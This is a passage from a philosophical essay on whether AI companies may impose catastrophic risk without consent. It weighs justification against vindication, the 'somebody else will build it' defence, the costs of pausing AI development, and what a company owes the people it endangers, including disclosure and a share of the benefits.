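In a 2020 chapter, *Power, justification and vindication*, the political theorist David Owen draws a distinction between justification and vindication that is useful for this case. People can justify an act beforehand, without knowing how things will turn out. Vindication comes later, when they find that, all things considered, they have no reason to regret the act despite its moral costs. Vindication does not make the act justified in retrospect.

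In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska (2022) applies this to state secrets. One of her cases is the Manhattan Project, which one defender considers legitimate because it seemed necessary for the survival of American democracy. She replies that authority has to exist in advance, so it needs rules that somebody can state in advance. Necessity tends to destroy such rules. If the law allows secrecy above a certain level of danger, a government facing an unforeseen threat can argue that the level is too high, and can lower it again for the next threat. After terrorists attacked Paris in 2015, the French government gained emergency powers to search homes and confine people without a judge's permission, and within weeks it was using them against climate activists. Anthropic has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival has already created the same danger, which raises the same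 worry.

In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, March 2026), Mokrosinska concludes that governments cannot authorize these emergency measures by appealing to necessity, though a community may later vindicate them. Her view is too strong if it means that no law can prepare for hard cases, since legislatures have written workable rules for undercover policing. But it is convincing against an executive who points to an emergency and accepts no limit in advance. A legislature that voted for a definite limit on risk would not need to appeal to necessity, so her argument does not rule out authorizing risk by such a vote.

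Vindication cannot guide a decision beforehand, because it depends on a result that nobody knows yet. Smith runs into the same problem by making permission to use geoengineering depend on its success. An executive deciding whether to release a model gets no help from being told that the release is permissible if it turns out well.

When the risk is extinction, the later verdict is also biased, because only survivors can give it. If each of a hundred planets had a company that released a model with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone there, about fifty planets would survive. Everyone on them would see that the gamble had succeeded, but they would see the same thing if the risk had been one percent. Their approval would therefore tell us very little about whether the companies had acted reasonably. Similarly, the survival of the atmosphere after the Trinity test did not show that anyone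 had agreed to the experiment.

### "Somebody else will build it"

The companies' main defence is that other people will impose the risk anyway. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming soon, whatever this company does.
2. The developers who would otherwise lead are more careless.
3. By taking part, the company lowers the total risk.
4. It has no safer way of lowering the risk as much.

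The first is a prediction about politics. Clark (2023), in *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering*, finds that the dispute over cooling the Earth centres on a similar prediction. If countries will cut their emissions too slowly to avoid catastrophe, research on geoengineering looks sensible. If a fast and fairly just energy transition is still possible, the research looks more like a distraction from safer measures. The AI companies' own conduct affects the outcome they are predicting, so they are not neutral forecasters. When each of five companies keeps going because the other four will, each helps make the others' prediction true. The heads of several leading companies publicly supported a slowdown in September, which makes the present speed look less inevitable, although Chinese developers might not follow.

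The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Anthropic scored highest in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, but its score was low. Every founder tends to think he is the careful one. Elon Musk has said that he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI. Whatever each of them did for safety, there are now four competitors where there might have been one.

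The third premise can be false even if the company really is careful. Suppose its rivals would impose a 10 percent risk without it, and its good example brings their risk down to 8 percent. If the company's own models add an independent risk of 3 percent, the total is

1 − 0.92 × 0.97 ≈ 10.8 percent,

so everybody is worse off than if it had stayed out. The company lowers the total only if its own models add less than about 2.2 percent. If its presence also makes the rivals hurry, it has to be safer still.

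To satisfy the fourth premise, the company would need to have compared building frontier models with alternatives, such as campaigning for a treaty or doing safety research on weaker models. It would also need to repeat the comparison as circumstances change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer thought that bombing German cities became simply immoral once the danger of a Nazi victory had passed. A company that joined the race when nobody else took safety seriously might lose its excuse if governments became able to enforce a slowdown.

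If all four premises are true, taking part may well be the lesser evil, but that does not give the company authority. Suppose a reckless captain is about to force a crowd of passengers onto his ferry in a storm, and a better captain pushes them onto his own boat instead and locks the doors. The better captain has reduced their chance of drowning, and perhaps he should have done it. But they never agreed to sail, and the fact that the other captain would not have asked them either does not give him their permission. If he later passes a harbour where they could get off, he has to stop.

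### Who authorizes a pause?

Delaying advanced AI also affects everyone, and nobody has asked the world's patients whether they accept the delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Even if advanced AI could save only a tenth of them, a year's delay would mean about six million preventable deaths.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Governments might set up oppressive surveillance to enforce the pause, or never lift it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, making progress explosive and more dangerous when development resumed. A company that stopped alone might let a careless rival take the lead. On this view, refusing a risk needs as much authority as taking one, because refusing can also lead to harm.

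One reply uses the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. This works well when a company restrains itself, because the company only leaves people with illnesses they already had. It works less well for a government that bans everyone from building AI, because stopping a rescuer is worse than failing to rescue. A bystander who stops a lifeguard from reaching a drowning man cannot say that he merely let the man drown. He would have a better defence if her rescue might drown everyone else on the beach. A government that bans dangerous AI could offer that defence, but it would need good evidence of the danger and, for a long ban, a democratic mandate.

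The other reply is that a legislature can end a pause it regrets, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Some of the losses from a pause could still be permanent, however. A woman who dies of cancer during the pause cannot benefit from treatments developed after it ends, and a country that falls behind a hostile rival may never catch up. Supporters of a pause should therefore have it expire unless a legislature votes to renew it, and should try to speed up medical research that does not need the most dangerous systems.

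In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability for superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn fastest when they can study the real system. Such a pause would leave time to consult the public. Bostrom would probably oppose slowing down before that point, and he stresses that his models do not by themselves imply a policy.

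The symmetry between pausing and releasing is therefore only partial. Some default has to apply when nobody can decide for everyone, and a limited pause leaves more options open than a release that might kill the people who would choose among them.

### What the company would owe

A company that goes ahead without authority, even for good reasons, has obligations to the people it endangers, and the most urgent is disclosure. Hall points out that citizens can tell a justified wrong from an ordinary one only if they have the evidence, and that existing democracies rarely give it to them. The company should publish its estimate of the risk as a probability, along with the views of employees who think the estimate is too low, and should report near misses promptly. If it has to keep some evidence secret, it should say so, explain why, and give the evidence to an independent body that can release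 it later. Mokrosinska reports that Thompson similarly thought governments should be open about having secrets even when they cannot reveal them.

An AI company should also help create institutions that could refuse to authorize the risk. For geoengineering, Smith thinks researchers have a duty to build scientific capacity around the world, so that vulnerable countries can judge and use the technology for themselves. If those countries have to rely on a richer partner, he suggests independent audits, funding in stages, and real control over what the partner does. He doubts that they could legitimately delegate the work to a for-profit company unless they owned part of the company.

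An AI company could adapt these ideas by paying into a fund, outside its control, that governments in Africa and South Asia could use to hire their own evaluators. It could also let an outside body release the money for each new stage of development only after an audit. At the least, it should not lobby against laws that would let a regulator stop it.

The last debt is a share of the benefits. A company that cites the deaths of sick and poor people as a reason to hurry owes sick and poor people the resulting cures at a price they can afford. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their stakes, which is generous, but they can choose who receives that money, and this debt is owed to particular people. The company should also set money aside before each release for disasters that leave survivors.

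None of this supplies the missing consent, but it gives the people at risk a better chance to refuse. If a body that could speak for them did refuse, the company would have to stop, even if it still expected its rivals to carry on.
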